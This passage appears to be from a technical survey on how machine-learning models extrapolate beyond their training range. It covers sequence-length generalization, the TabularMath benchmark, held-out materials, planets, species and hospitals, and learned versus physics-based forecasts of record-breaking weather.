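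Even the complete map needs enough data to cover the torus. For a function of four inputs that all interact, R² outside the training range was −0.78 with 81 training examples, 0.66 with 256 and 0.99 with 625. These sample sizes are 3⁴, 4⁴ and 5⁴, or three, four and five examples per input. Aguilar's group puts the threshold at about four per input, but when all the inputs interacted, it took five to get R² above 0.95. At five per input, a function of 20 interacting inputs would need 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, examples. Functions in which fewer inputs interact need less data. With 256 examples, R² was 0.99 when at most three of the four inputs interacted.

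Too little data is at least easy to detect. With the exact features, R² was almost the same inside and outside the training range in every case, because both tests then measure interpolation on the same torus.

### Sequences longer than those in training

A sequence can lie outside the training range by being longer than any in the training data. Aguilar and colleagues built a task in which the correct label at position t depends only on the remainder when t is divided by a period P. A random table assigns one of 256 labels to each remainder, and the symbols in the sequence carry no information. The models trained on four periods and were tested on the next two.

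The group tested a transformer, which receives each position as a set of numbers called a position encoding. They also added the same encodings to Mamba and S4D, two models that process a sequence in order. When the encoding was a sine and cosine of exactly period P, every model had an average error of at most about 0.2% on the later positions. The standard sinusoidal encoding, which uses waves of many fixed frequencies, gave zero error in training but 98% to 99% error beyond it, close to the 99.6% expected from random guessing. Training did not reliably find the right frequency. When it could adjust a single frequency and P was 64, the transformer's error was 5.7% in the training range and 66.4% outside it.

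Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) had already linked extrapolation to a network's architecture in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained 20,910 models on short sequences from 15 tasks and tested them on longer ones. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the kind of memory an ideal machine would need to solve them. Regular tasks, such as modular arithmetic, need only a fixed number of internal states. Reversing a string needs a stack, a memory that returns the last item stored first. Binary addition is harder still and needs a tape that the machine can read and write at any position.

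Transformers failed to extrapolate on tasks above the regular level, as did simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. LSTMs, recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, also managed tasks that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on the tasks that need one. For some architectures, more data and longer training never helped, although the models could fit the training sequences perfectly. Delétang and colleagues reported the best of ten random starts for each setting, which makes the failures more convincing but means that a typical run may do worse than the reported successes.

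Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. One task was parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. A simple recurrent network was 100% accurate on the longer sequences, while transformers with two different position encodings scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

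Pert's group then designed a network that merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, then merges the results the same way until one summary remains. Its starting weights favour merging rules that, like addition, give the same result however the symbols are grouped. The network reached 100% accuracy on 18 of 21 regular tasks, and at least 99.9% on the other three after training on longer sequences. The group attributes the remaining errors to combinations missing from the short training sequences. On ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists of numbers, every model they tested, including their own, became less accurate on sequences longer than those used in training.

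Transformers can extrapolate to longer sequences on some regular languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested them on 50 such languages and found that accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length if the rule belonged to C-RASP, a class of simple programs based on counting. For other rules, accuracy usually collapsed soon after the training length. Whether a transformer can handle longer sequences therefore depends largely on whether its architecture can carry out the rule at any length.

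### Tables computed by programs

*TabularMath* tests whether models can recover an exact calculation from a table. Its tables come from 100 school-level word problems in the GSM8K collection and 14 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The language model GPT-5 converted each problem into two programs, one that generates suitable inputs and one that calculates the answer. In an example from the paper, the inputs are a price p, a discount d and a tax rate t, and the answer is p(1 − d)(1 + t), so an item priced at $125 with a 20% discount and 8% tax costs $108. Each problem yields a table of 2,048 rows without noise, and the models receive only the numbers.

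To push the test answers beyond the training range, the benchmark sorts the rows by answer and holds out the top fifth. In the main experiments, each model had 102 training rows and 26 test rows. On the school-level problems, 96.2% of the test answers were higher than every training answer, but in 82.3% of the test rows every input was within its training range. Most of the test rows are therefore new combinations of familiar values. For example, a high price, a small discount and a high tax rate can together give a total higher than any in training.

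An answer counts as correct if it rounds to the right whole number. The table shows average accuracy on the school-level problems for a random test set and for the top fifth, and the median R² for the top fifth.

| Method | Accuracy, random rows | Accuracy, top fifth | R², top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| TabM (neural network) | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
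| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Linear regression | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| Degree-2 polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| PySR (symbolic regression) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (language model) | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| Highest training answer | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |

None of the four tree ensembles in the benchmark got more than 0.2% of the top fifth right. *TabularMath* says that none of them can predict above the highest training answer, but this is strictly true only of the random forest, since boosted trees can add up separate effects. Always predicting the highest training answer did better than the forest on both accuracy and R². It was occasionally right because of ties, and its R² was higher because the forest averages in lower answers.

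TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend beyond the range of the training answers but seldom hit the exact value. On 42 of the 100 problems its R² in the top fifth was above 0.8, but on 33 of those its accuracy was below 20%. Rounded accuracy is a harsh measure, because a prediction that is always one unit too high scores zero even if its R² is close to 1. Such an error hardly matters in a demand forecast, but it does in a pricing rule. More data improved interpolation but barely helped extrapolation. When the table grew from 128 to 2,048 rows, TabPFN v2.5's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 62.0% on random rows and from 7.8% to 8.2% on the top fifth. A third version of TabPFN has since appeared, though *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes its architectural changes as improvements in scalability.

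PySR searches for a formula that fits the data, a method called symbolic regression. It answered every row in the top fifth correctly on 72 of the 100 problems, so the training rows usually contained enough information to find the rule. Its accuracy was 76.5% when every input was within its training range and 69.8% otherwise. However, PySR had a considerable advantage because it built its formulas from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, rounding down and absolute values, the operations that school problems tend to use. It also received only the original numerical inputs, while the tabular models had to learn from an average of 45 columns, including remainders and logarithms, with only 102 rows.

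Results by type of calculation confirm how much this match matters. On the 14 linear problems, linear regression got every answer in the top fifth right and TabPFN v2.5 got 33.5%. On the 11 problems that only multiply or divide, a linear regression on logarithms got every answer right and TabPFN v2.5 got 0.3%. PySR scored 58.2% on the 49 problems that fit no simple formula type, such as those with conditions or whole-number operations, and at least 82% on every other type. TabPFN v2.5 scored 1.2% on those 49 problems.

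GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from 2025, received the rows as text. It got every answer in the top fifth right on 32 problems and none right on 49, as one would expect if it either found the rule or missed it completely. On the competition problems, no method got more than about 18% of the top fifth right. GPT-OSS-120B was the only language model in the comparison, so these results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

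### Robots slightly outside the design range

Small departures from the training range can be harmless, and sometimes the error falls. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained four neural operators, networks whose output is a whole function, to model flexible robots that bend when tendons pull on them. The networks predicted a robot's shape along its length from its design and the tension in each tendon. A physics simulator supplied 80,000 training examples and the correct shapes for the tests. For the extrapolation test, the researchers set every input above the upper end of its training range, by 0% to 5% in the mildest case and by 15% to 20% in the most extreme.

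Accuracy was about 90% inside the training range and rose to as much as 97% for some models when the inputs were up to 5% beyond it. Frieden and colleagues explain that the new designs were stiffer, so they bent less and their shapes were easier to predict. The bending stiffness of a round rod is proportional to the fourth power of its radius. Radii in training ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres, so the thickest backbones are 81 times as stiff as the thinnest ones of the same material. The test designs all had thick backbones of stiff material, while the training range also includes many flexible designs. The improvement therefore reflects easier cases, and a fairer comparison would use equally stiff designs from just inside the range.

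Further outside the training range, the errors grew quickly for three of the four models. The fourth and simplest model is a network with tanh activations that predicts the tendon positions directly. Its error levelled off, and it became the most accurate model at the largest distances from the training range. A similar network, which predicts the position and orientation of the backbone instead, was the most accurate model inside the training range and the least accurate outside it.

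## Tests on held-out materials, planets, species and hospitals

With real measurements, researchers usually cannot compute the right answer outside the training range, so they withhold part of their data from training and use it as a test. In leave-one-group-out testing, they train a model on all groups except one, such as a chemical element, a species or a hospital, test it on that group, and repeat this for the other groups. A related test withholds the examples with the largest responses instead.

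These tests require no knowledge of the true law, and they resemble the way people use models, such as to make predictions for a hospital that supplied no training data. But a new group may not contain inputs outside the training range. If the table of brake tests covered ten manufacturers, leaving one out would probably be an easy test, because its cars would weigh about as much as the others and brake from the same speeds. Leaving out every stop from above 60 km/h would be a much harder test.

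Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, measured how much a model's test error depends on which group is held out. One of their datasets lists 1,670 values of the energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal, from only 250 crystal structures. A random split therefore puts nearly identical cases from the same crystal into both the training and the test data. The random split understated the error for crystals with a new combination of elements by about 30%. The error for crystals containing an element absent from training was about 2.5 times the random-split error.

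### Leaving out a chemical element

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 leave-one-group-out tests on three databases of computed material properties. The tests focus on formation energy, the energy per atom that a compound gains or loses when it forms from pure elements. In the magnesium task, for example, the models train on every material without magnesium and predict the formation energy of every material with it.

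The group compared five kinds of model. Random forests and XGBoost used 273 numerical descriptors of each material's composition and structure. A neural network used features of the electron density, and a graph network called ALIGNN used the arrangement of the atoms. LLM-Prop, a language model, used a text description of the crystal.

Most of the tasks were easy. On the Materials Project database, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of training, and XGBoost did for 68%. ALIGNN also scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when Li's group removed the fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table. New crystal symmetries were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every symmetry group (space group). A slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry, so removing all cubic crystals still leaves very similar structures in the training data.

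But an R² of 0.95 is a lenient standard. ALIGNN scored 0.996 on a random split, and if the energies are equally spread out in both tests, a fall to 0.95 means the typical error is about 3.5 times as large.

The models can handle a missing element because most of them receive it as a set of attributes, such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table. These attributes often fall among those of other elements. LLM-Prop receives only a symbol, which has no built-in similarity to any other symbol. It was the worst model on most of the missing elements, despite good accuracy on random splits. In *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, Fu, Omee and Hu (2024) likewise found that networks predicted unfamiliar materials better from physical attributes than from a separate yes-or-no column for each element.

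With suitable attributes, even a small dataset can be enough for a model to make good predictions for an element missing from its training data. Li and colleagues used about 1,200 structures made only of the six elements from chromium to copper. XGBoost's R² for an element left out of training was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

The worst failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Every model predicted formation energies that were too high for hydrogen and fluorine compounds, and for both elements R² fell below zero. The errors were partly systematic. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so they could still help to rank materials. When Li's group trained a second model to correct the first, the corrections depended much more on chemical features than on structural ones. This suggests that these elements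 follow a different relationship between chemistry and energy, which a model cannot learn from the other elements. The random forest, the least accurate model on a random split of this database, was the best or second best on all three elements.

### New names for familiar inputs

To find out which test materials were really unfamiliar, Li and colleagues took the numbers that a trained network computes for each material and compressed them to two coordinates. They then measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material, and counted a test material as outside the training region if that density fell below a fixed threshold.

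By this measure, 76% of the magnesium compounds were inside the training region. For oxygen, 87% of the compounds were outside and had an R² close to zero, while some of those inside had an R² above 0.9. When Li's group trained only on materials with fewer than five elements, 92% of the test materials with five or more were still inside the training region. Earlier researchers had presented success on such materials as an emergent ability of large networks.

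The map is a rough guide, because compressing data to two dimensions can make points look enclosed when they are not, as Balestriero and colleagues showed. Density on the map predicted the error of individual materials only imperfectly, but it did separate groups of good predictions from groups of bad ones. Whether a material lies outside the training range also depends on how one describes it. Every magnesium compound lies outside the range of a magnesium-free training set if the input is a chemical formula, but most lie inside if the input is a list of physical attributes.

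### When more data helps

More training data helped on the easy tasks but not on the hard ones. As Li's group raised the number of fluorine-free training materials from 100 to 100,000, ALIGNN's error on other fluorine-free materials kept falling, while its error on fluorine compounds kept rising. On the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials increased the error on hydrogen compounds fivefold. Longer training had a similar effect on XGBoost, whose error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds of boosting and then rose. Training could in principle stop at that point, but finding it requires some fluorine data. Witman and Schindler also found that extra data reduced the error for new combinations of known elements but not for missing elements.

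Noda, Wakiuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Extrapolative Predictions of Material Properties through Learning to Learn*, divided 69,480 simulated polymers into 20 chemical classes and left out one class at a time. Errors on the left-out class fell almost steadily as the training set grew from 950 to 38,000 polymers. The group also trained a network on many small practice tasks, each of which involved predicting a polymer's property from a sample of other polymers, often from different classes. This network beat an ordinary one on most left-out classes. For many classes, however, it was less accurate than an ordinary network that had seen examples of the class, and Noda and colleagues concluded that their method does not provide a fundamental ability to extrapolate.

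Results also vary for interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. *Learning Between the Lines* (2026) describes a potential trained on alloys of 12 metals and on pure gold, then tested on 1,992 structures that combine gold with one of the other metals. It concludes that a model can largely infer the missing interactions from other metals, and that a little alloy data should be enough for high accuracy. By contrast, in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) found that errors were often ten times higher on unseen molecules than on familiar ones, even for models pretrained on millions of molecules. They had chosen unseen molecules that a model should handle if it had learned the underlying physics.

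Held-out groups can also help choose a model's features. *MOTIF* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose ways of grouping the training materials, held out some of the groups, and kept the groupings that improved predictions. This method made predictions more robust for perovskite crystals with unfamiliar organic components, but strong classical methods of choosing features were competitive.

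### Property values above the training range

People who search for new materials often want a property value higher than any on record. Holding out the most extreme values directly tests whether a model can predict them, although the inputs may resemble those in training. *BOOM*, a 2025 benchmark by Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, does this for ten molecular properties. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on the held-out extremes as on ordinary test molecules. The weaker models distinguished extreme molecules from ordinary ones, but gave them values near the edge of the training range. Some models predicted heat capacity nearly as well for extreme molecules as for ordinary ones, but none did well on properties that depend on electronic structure, such as the gap between the highest filled and lowest empty energy levels.

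Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, tried to get past the edge by predicting from comparisons. Their method, bilinear transduction, starts from a known material, the anchor, and uses the difference between its features and those of the new material:

prediction = f(x_new − x_anchor) · g(x_anchor).

Here f and g are neural networks that each output a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In training, the anchor always has a lower property value than the material to predict, so the model learns to predict values higher than the anchor's. For a new material, the method picks the anchor whose difference from it is most like a difference between two training materials.

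For example, to predict the stiffness of B₄ReU, a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium, the method used BiHoPd as the anchor. The training data contained a similar pair, B₄ReTh and BiDyPd, in which thorium replaces uranium and dysprosium replaces holmium. The training data therefore included the anchor and the difference, or close matches to them, but not their combination. The method relies on similar changes in composition having similar effects.

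Segal's group held out the 5% of materials with the highest values of each property. Their method had the lowest average error on 10 of 12 tasks with solids and on all four with molecules. The gains were mostly moderate. For bulk modulus, a measure of stiffness, its error on Materials Project data was 45.8 gigapascals, compared with 57.8 for the best competing method. For measured band gaps, its error was 2.54 electronvolts, compared with 2.70. An error of 2.54 electronvolts is more than twice the band gap of silicon.

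The group also measured what share of each model's top-ranked candidates belonged at the top, correcting for how rare such materials are. For bulk modulus, the share rose from 22% to 60%. For shear modulus in another database, it was 7%, no better than for two of the three competing models.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, took three graph networks pretrained on molecules attached to surfaces, froze their weights, and used the numbers the networks compute as input features for a simple regression. For comparison, they trained all the weights of one graph network on the same task (end-to-end training).

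They first tested both methods on layered crystals with other atoms between the layers. They then trained on alloys from the 2018 release of the Materials Project and tested on alloys added by 2021. Formation energies reached 1.575 electronvolts per atom in the older alloys and 4.416 in the newer ones. The table gives root-mean-square errors in electronvolts per atom.

| Test | Frozen features, simple regression | End-to-end network |
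|---|---|---|
| Layered crystals, random split | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Layered crystals, new host structures | 0.099 | 0.120 |
| Layered crystals, energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| Newer alloys, energies within the old range | 0.151 | 0.332 |
| Newer alloys, energies above the old range | 0.881 | 2.778 |

The frozen features cut the error above the old range by 68%, but that error was still almost six times the error within the range. Judging by the overall errors, only about 9% of the newer alloys lay above the range, so a single average would hide much of the problem.

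Sugiura and Mizoguchi argue that end-to-end training ties a network's outputs to the range of the training responses, while a simple regression continues the trend. But the same kind of regression on standard descriptors had an error of 2.262 for values above the training range, so regression alone was not enough. The comparison also somewhat favours the frozen features, because they come from three networks and are compared with a single network. Not all networks are tied to the training range, since the ReLU networks described earlier diverge outside it.

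The method had unusually large errors on graphite and on layered crystals containing yttrium. Yttrium was rare in the training crystals. Carbon was common in the training data, but graphite's electrons spread across whole layers, unlike those in the other host crystals. Lithium was absent from pretraining but didn't cause large errors, because many of the training crystals contained it.

Pretraining does not always help with extreme values. Antoniuk and colleagues found that pretraining three chemical language models on large collections of molecules reduced their errors on ordinary test molecules by 12% to 35%, but left their errors on the extremes almost unchanged. In another experiment, they pretrained a graph network to predict a different property of the same molecules. This reduced its errors on the extremes when the two properties were strongly correlated, but increased them when the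 correlation was weak.

### Planets on wider orbits

Aguilar and colleagues repeated their synthetic experiments with real data, including a catalogue of planets around other stars. The task was to predict the time a planet takes to complete an orbit, T, from its distance to the star, a, and the star's mass, M. Kepler's third law makes T proportional to a^1.5/M^0.5 if the planet is much lighter than the star, so

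log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant.

The training set held 1,881 planets that orbit within 0.5 astronomical units (AU) of their stars, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The 481 test planets orbit at 0.5 to 20 AU. A planet at 20 AU takes about 250 times as long to complete an orbit as one at 0.5 AU around the same star. The table gives the errors on the test planets.

| Model | Distance and mass as inputs | Their logarithms as inputs |
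|---|---|---|
| MLP | 79.0% | 60.9% |
| TabPFN | 70.3% | 27.6% |
| Linear regression | 63.1% | 3.8% |

The MLP's error on planets within the training range was only 6.9% with the raw inputs and 4.4% with logarithms. As with the synthetic power law, only a model that continues a straight line, such as linear regression, benefits fully from the logarithms. The regression's fitted exponents were 1.493 and −0.493. Taking the logarithm of the mass but not the distance raised the regression's error above 9,999%.

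The 3.8% error probably makes the method look better on field data than it is. For many planets, astronomers calculate the distance from the measured orbital period using Kepler's law, so the law is partly built into the catalogue. The MLP's failure is still a clear case of extrapolation, because every test planet is farther from its star than any training planet is.

### Genes in other species

In the DNA experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers to tell whether a stretch of 300 DNA letters codes for a protein. All the training examples came from baker's yeast, and the tests covered five other organisms. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

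One transformer used a standard position encoding. Another also received features based on the genetic code, in which three letters specify one amino acid. These features measure patterns that repeat every three letters, count the signals that end a protein, and record the mix of amino acids. The table orders the organisms by how much their share of the letters G and C differs from that of baker's yeast.

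| Organism | Share of G and C | Standard encoding | With genetic-code features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast (held-back chromosome) | 38% | 0.745 | 0.962 |
| *S. pombe* (another yeast) | 36% | 0.823 | 0.953 |
| *B. subtilis* | 44% | 0.667 | 0.926 |
| *E. coli* | 50% | 0.599 | 0.839 |
| *P. falciparum* (malaria parasite) | 19% | 0.606 | 0.960 |
| *M. tuberculosis* | 65% | 0.459 | 0.750 |

Here too, species alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. The standard transformer did better on the other yeast than on the one it was trained on. It generally got worse as the share of G and C bases moved away from 38%, and it did worse than guessing on tuberculosis bacteria.

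The genetic-code features helped in every species because these organisms build proteins in almost the same way. But the features also raised the score on baker's yeast itself by 0.217, which means much of the gain comes from a better model of coding DNA in general. Even with these features, the score for tuberculosis bacteria was 0.212 lower than for baker's yeast.

### Tumour images from another hospital

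A model can also fail at a new site because the site records the same things differently. Aguilar's group trained an image network to detect tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals. Its AUC was 0.998 on new patches from those hospitals but 0.754 on patches from a fourth hospital. Laboratories dye tissue before photographing it, and their dyes and procedures differ. Only 29% of the fourth hospital's patches had an average colour within the region that contains 95% of the training patches.

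Stain normalisation estimates the amount of each dye in every part of an image, then redraws the image with one standard pair of dye colours. The researchers took these colours from a single training patch and used no statistics from the fourth hospital. After normalisation, 95% of the fourth hospital's patches fell within the training region for colour. A network trained and tested on normalised images had an AUC of 0.984 and an accuracy of 94% at that hospital, compared with an accuracy of 68% without normalisation.

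The colours were outside their usual range, but the difference between tumour and healthy tissue had presumably stayed the same, so the remedy was to remove the irrelevant variation in colour. This would not work for the planets, because distance largely determines the orbital period, and removing differences in distance would remove most of the information needed to predict it. Rescaling the inputs would not help with hydrogen compounds either, because it cannot supply the information the models lacked about how hydrogen bonds.

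Giving each colour channel the same average and spread in every image raised the AUC at the fourth hospital to 0.987, without a physical model of the dyes. Randomly varying the colours during training raised it to 0.969. Applying one fixed colour change to all images lowered it to 0.631, because images from different hospitals still differed.

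## Weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting is one of the largest tests of learned models beyond the range of their training data, because a local record is broken somewhere on Earth almost every day. Physics-based models solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid. Their resolution is limited and they only approximate processes such as storm clouds, but their equations don't change when the weather passes a historical record, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record*.

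A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state, usually six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to ten days or more. Most of these networks are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The training data typically run from 1979 to about 2017, so they contain only about 39 Julys for any one place.

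### Three learned models against HRES

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics-based forecast. It defines a record separately for each variable, calendar month and grid cell. A cell's July heat record, for example, is its highest July temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. For 2020, the paper counts 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. Roughly one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked was a heat record.

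Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather for temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had lower errors than all three at almost every lead time (how far in advance a forecast is made), and the gap was largest for short-range forecasts. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. This underestimation grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, and was much smaller in HRES.

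Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in each location's training data. They found that the same pattern held for 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

### Why a perfect average looks too low

In October 2026, two groups argued that much of this pattern comes from the design of the test. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, so they give a single value for each place and time. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that training on squared error makes this value an estimate of the average of the outcomes that could follow, because the average has the lowest expected squared error. HRES instead simulates one way the weather could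 develop.

Suppose the July record is 40°C, and the conditions three days earlier can lead to five equally likely temperatures: 35, 37, 39, 41 and 43°C. A model that perfectly forecasts the average will predict 39°C whenever these conditions occur.

| Days in the test | Average temperature | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 39°C | 39°C | 0°C |
| Days above the record | 42°C | 39°C | −3°C |
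| Days more than 2°C above the record | 43°C | 39°C | −4°C |

The forecast is the same in every row. It looks too low in the second and third rows because the test excludes the cooler days, when the forecast was too high or exactly right.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this for any distribution of outcomes. Let Z be the outcome, I the information available to the forecaster, and μ the average of Z given I. If Z has some chance of exceeding a threshold u and some chance of not exceeding it, then

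E[μ − Z | I, Z > u] < 0.

Raising u makes this average error more negative or leaves it unchanged. Real tests pool many weather situations, so their curves may not follow this rule exactly. Still, underestimation that grows with the margin does not by itself show that a model has a cap.

The example also explains why deterministic models forecast too few records. A model that always forecasts 39°C never forecasts a record above 40°C, although the real temperature exceeds 40°C on two days in five. A simulation that picked one of the five temperatures at random would forecast a record on two days in five, and HRES did forecast about the right number of records.

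But the example does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. A random pick is independent of the real outcome, so on record days it would also average 39°C, which is 3°C too low. Its root-mean-square error on those days would be 4.2°C, compared with 3.2°C for the perfect average. Wessel and colleagues attribute the low error of HRES on records to a single simulation not shrinking towards the average, but this cannot be the whole reason. HRES must also contain better information, tend towards higher values, or benefit from how the test measures the truth.

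### The choice of reference data

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate. Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against one estimate, ERA5, and HRES against another, HRES-fc0, which is the set of starting values for each HRES forecast. HRES-fc0 comes from a newer version of the European centre's model than ERA5 does, with a grid spacing of about 9 km instead of 31 km. Using separate estimates is a common convention meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two datasets.

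These differences are large for record-breaking events. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of two-day-ahead forecasts for record-breaking events in ERA5. Errors are in °C for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

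| Record | Scored against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Changing the reference data reverses the ranking of the forecasts for heat and cold. This also happens in ordinary weather, so it is not specific to records.

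Under the convention that Zhang's group used, the error on heat records is 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 to 1.48 for the learned models. This convention probably favours HRES in a less obvious way too. ERA5 determined which cases counted as records and also served as the truth for the learned models, so the selection effect applied to them in full. It applied less to HRES, because heat that is extreme in ERA5 tends to be slightly milder in HRES-fc0. HRES's error on these records was even lower than its error of 0.96 in all weather, but it rose to 1.16 when Van Velthoven's group also used HRES-fc0 to identify the records.

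The wind result is more robust, because HRES had the lowest error on observed wind records with every combination of reference data. Part of this advantage may come from a tendency to forecast strong winds, which would lower its error in a test that includes only observed records. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records, compared with 2,676 in ERA5 and 5,096 in HRES-fc0, while each learned model forecast fewer than 1,350. Where HRES and a learned model both forecast a wind record, the learned model had the lower error against ERA5, but the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

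Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections, so they also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and scored every model against HRES-fc0. HRES still had lower errors on records. It also did better in cases where HRES and operational GraphCast both forecast a record. This test does not select cases by their outcome. GraphCast had an advantage in these comparisons because its developers had fine-tuned the operational version on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. Selection and mismatched reference data therefore probably do not explain all of HRES's lead over the deterministic models.

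Learned forecasts may contain some of the missing information in a muted form. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical recalibration to every deterministic forecast before scoring it. After recalibration, GraphCast generally beats HRES on monthly records when both start from the European centre's data, while Pangu-Weather does so mainly for strong winds and low air pressure. The recalibration is fitted to the test data, so these scores measure potential skill, which users might not achieve when forecasting in advance.

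### Scoring a range of outcomes

Weather services run ensembles of dozens of forecasts, called members, for the same place and time, because a single average does not show how likely a record is. If 20 of 50 members exceed the existing record, the forecast probability of a new record is 40%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. For the five equally likely temperatures above, the correct probability is 40%. The table compares a forecast of 40% with one that always gives 100%.

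| Forecast probability of a record | Score on record days | Score on other days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

Scoring only the record days gives the exaggerated forecast a perfect score, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. When all days are scored, the correct probability has the best (lowest) expected score. A scoring rule is called proper if this is always true.

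A proper score can also take account of how extreme the weather is. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature is at most z, x the actual temperature and u the record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

∫_u^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate it with a record of 40°C and a bell-curve forecast with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the score is about 1.45, because the forecast gave such heat too little probability. If it stays at or below 40°C, the score is about 0.60, a penalty for the false alarm. Errors in the forecast below the record have no effect on this score.

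### Learned ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues used these scores to compare the European centre's physics-based, 50-member ensemble with two machine-learning ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of the GenCast model). They scored forecasts of heat over land in 2022 against HRES-fc0. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, lowered that ensemble's score by 14%.

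Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physics-based member even in forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

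These shares count only cases in which a record was broken, so an ensemble could get a low share by being too wide or too warm. The corrected physics-based ensemble had a share of 9% to 16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast too many records. Three days ahead, there were 0.72 observed records for every one it forecast. The ratio was 1.48 for the uncorrected ensemble, which forecast too few records, and 0.97 for WeatherNext 2, so the low share for WeatherNext 2 did not come from forecasting too many records.

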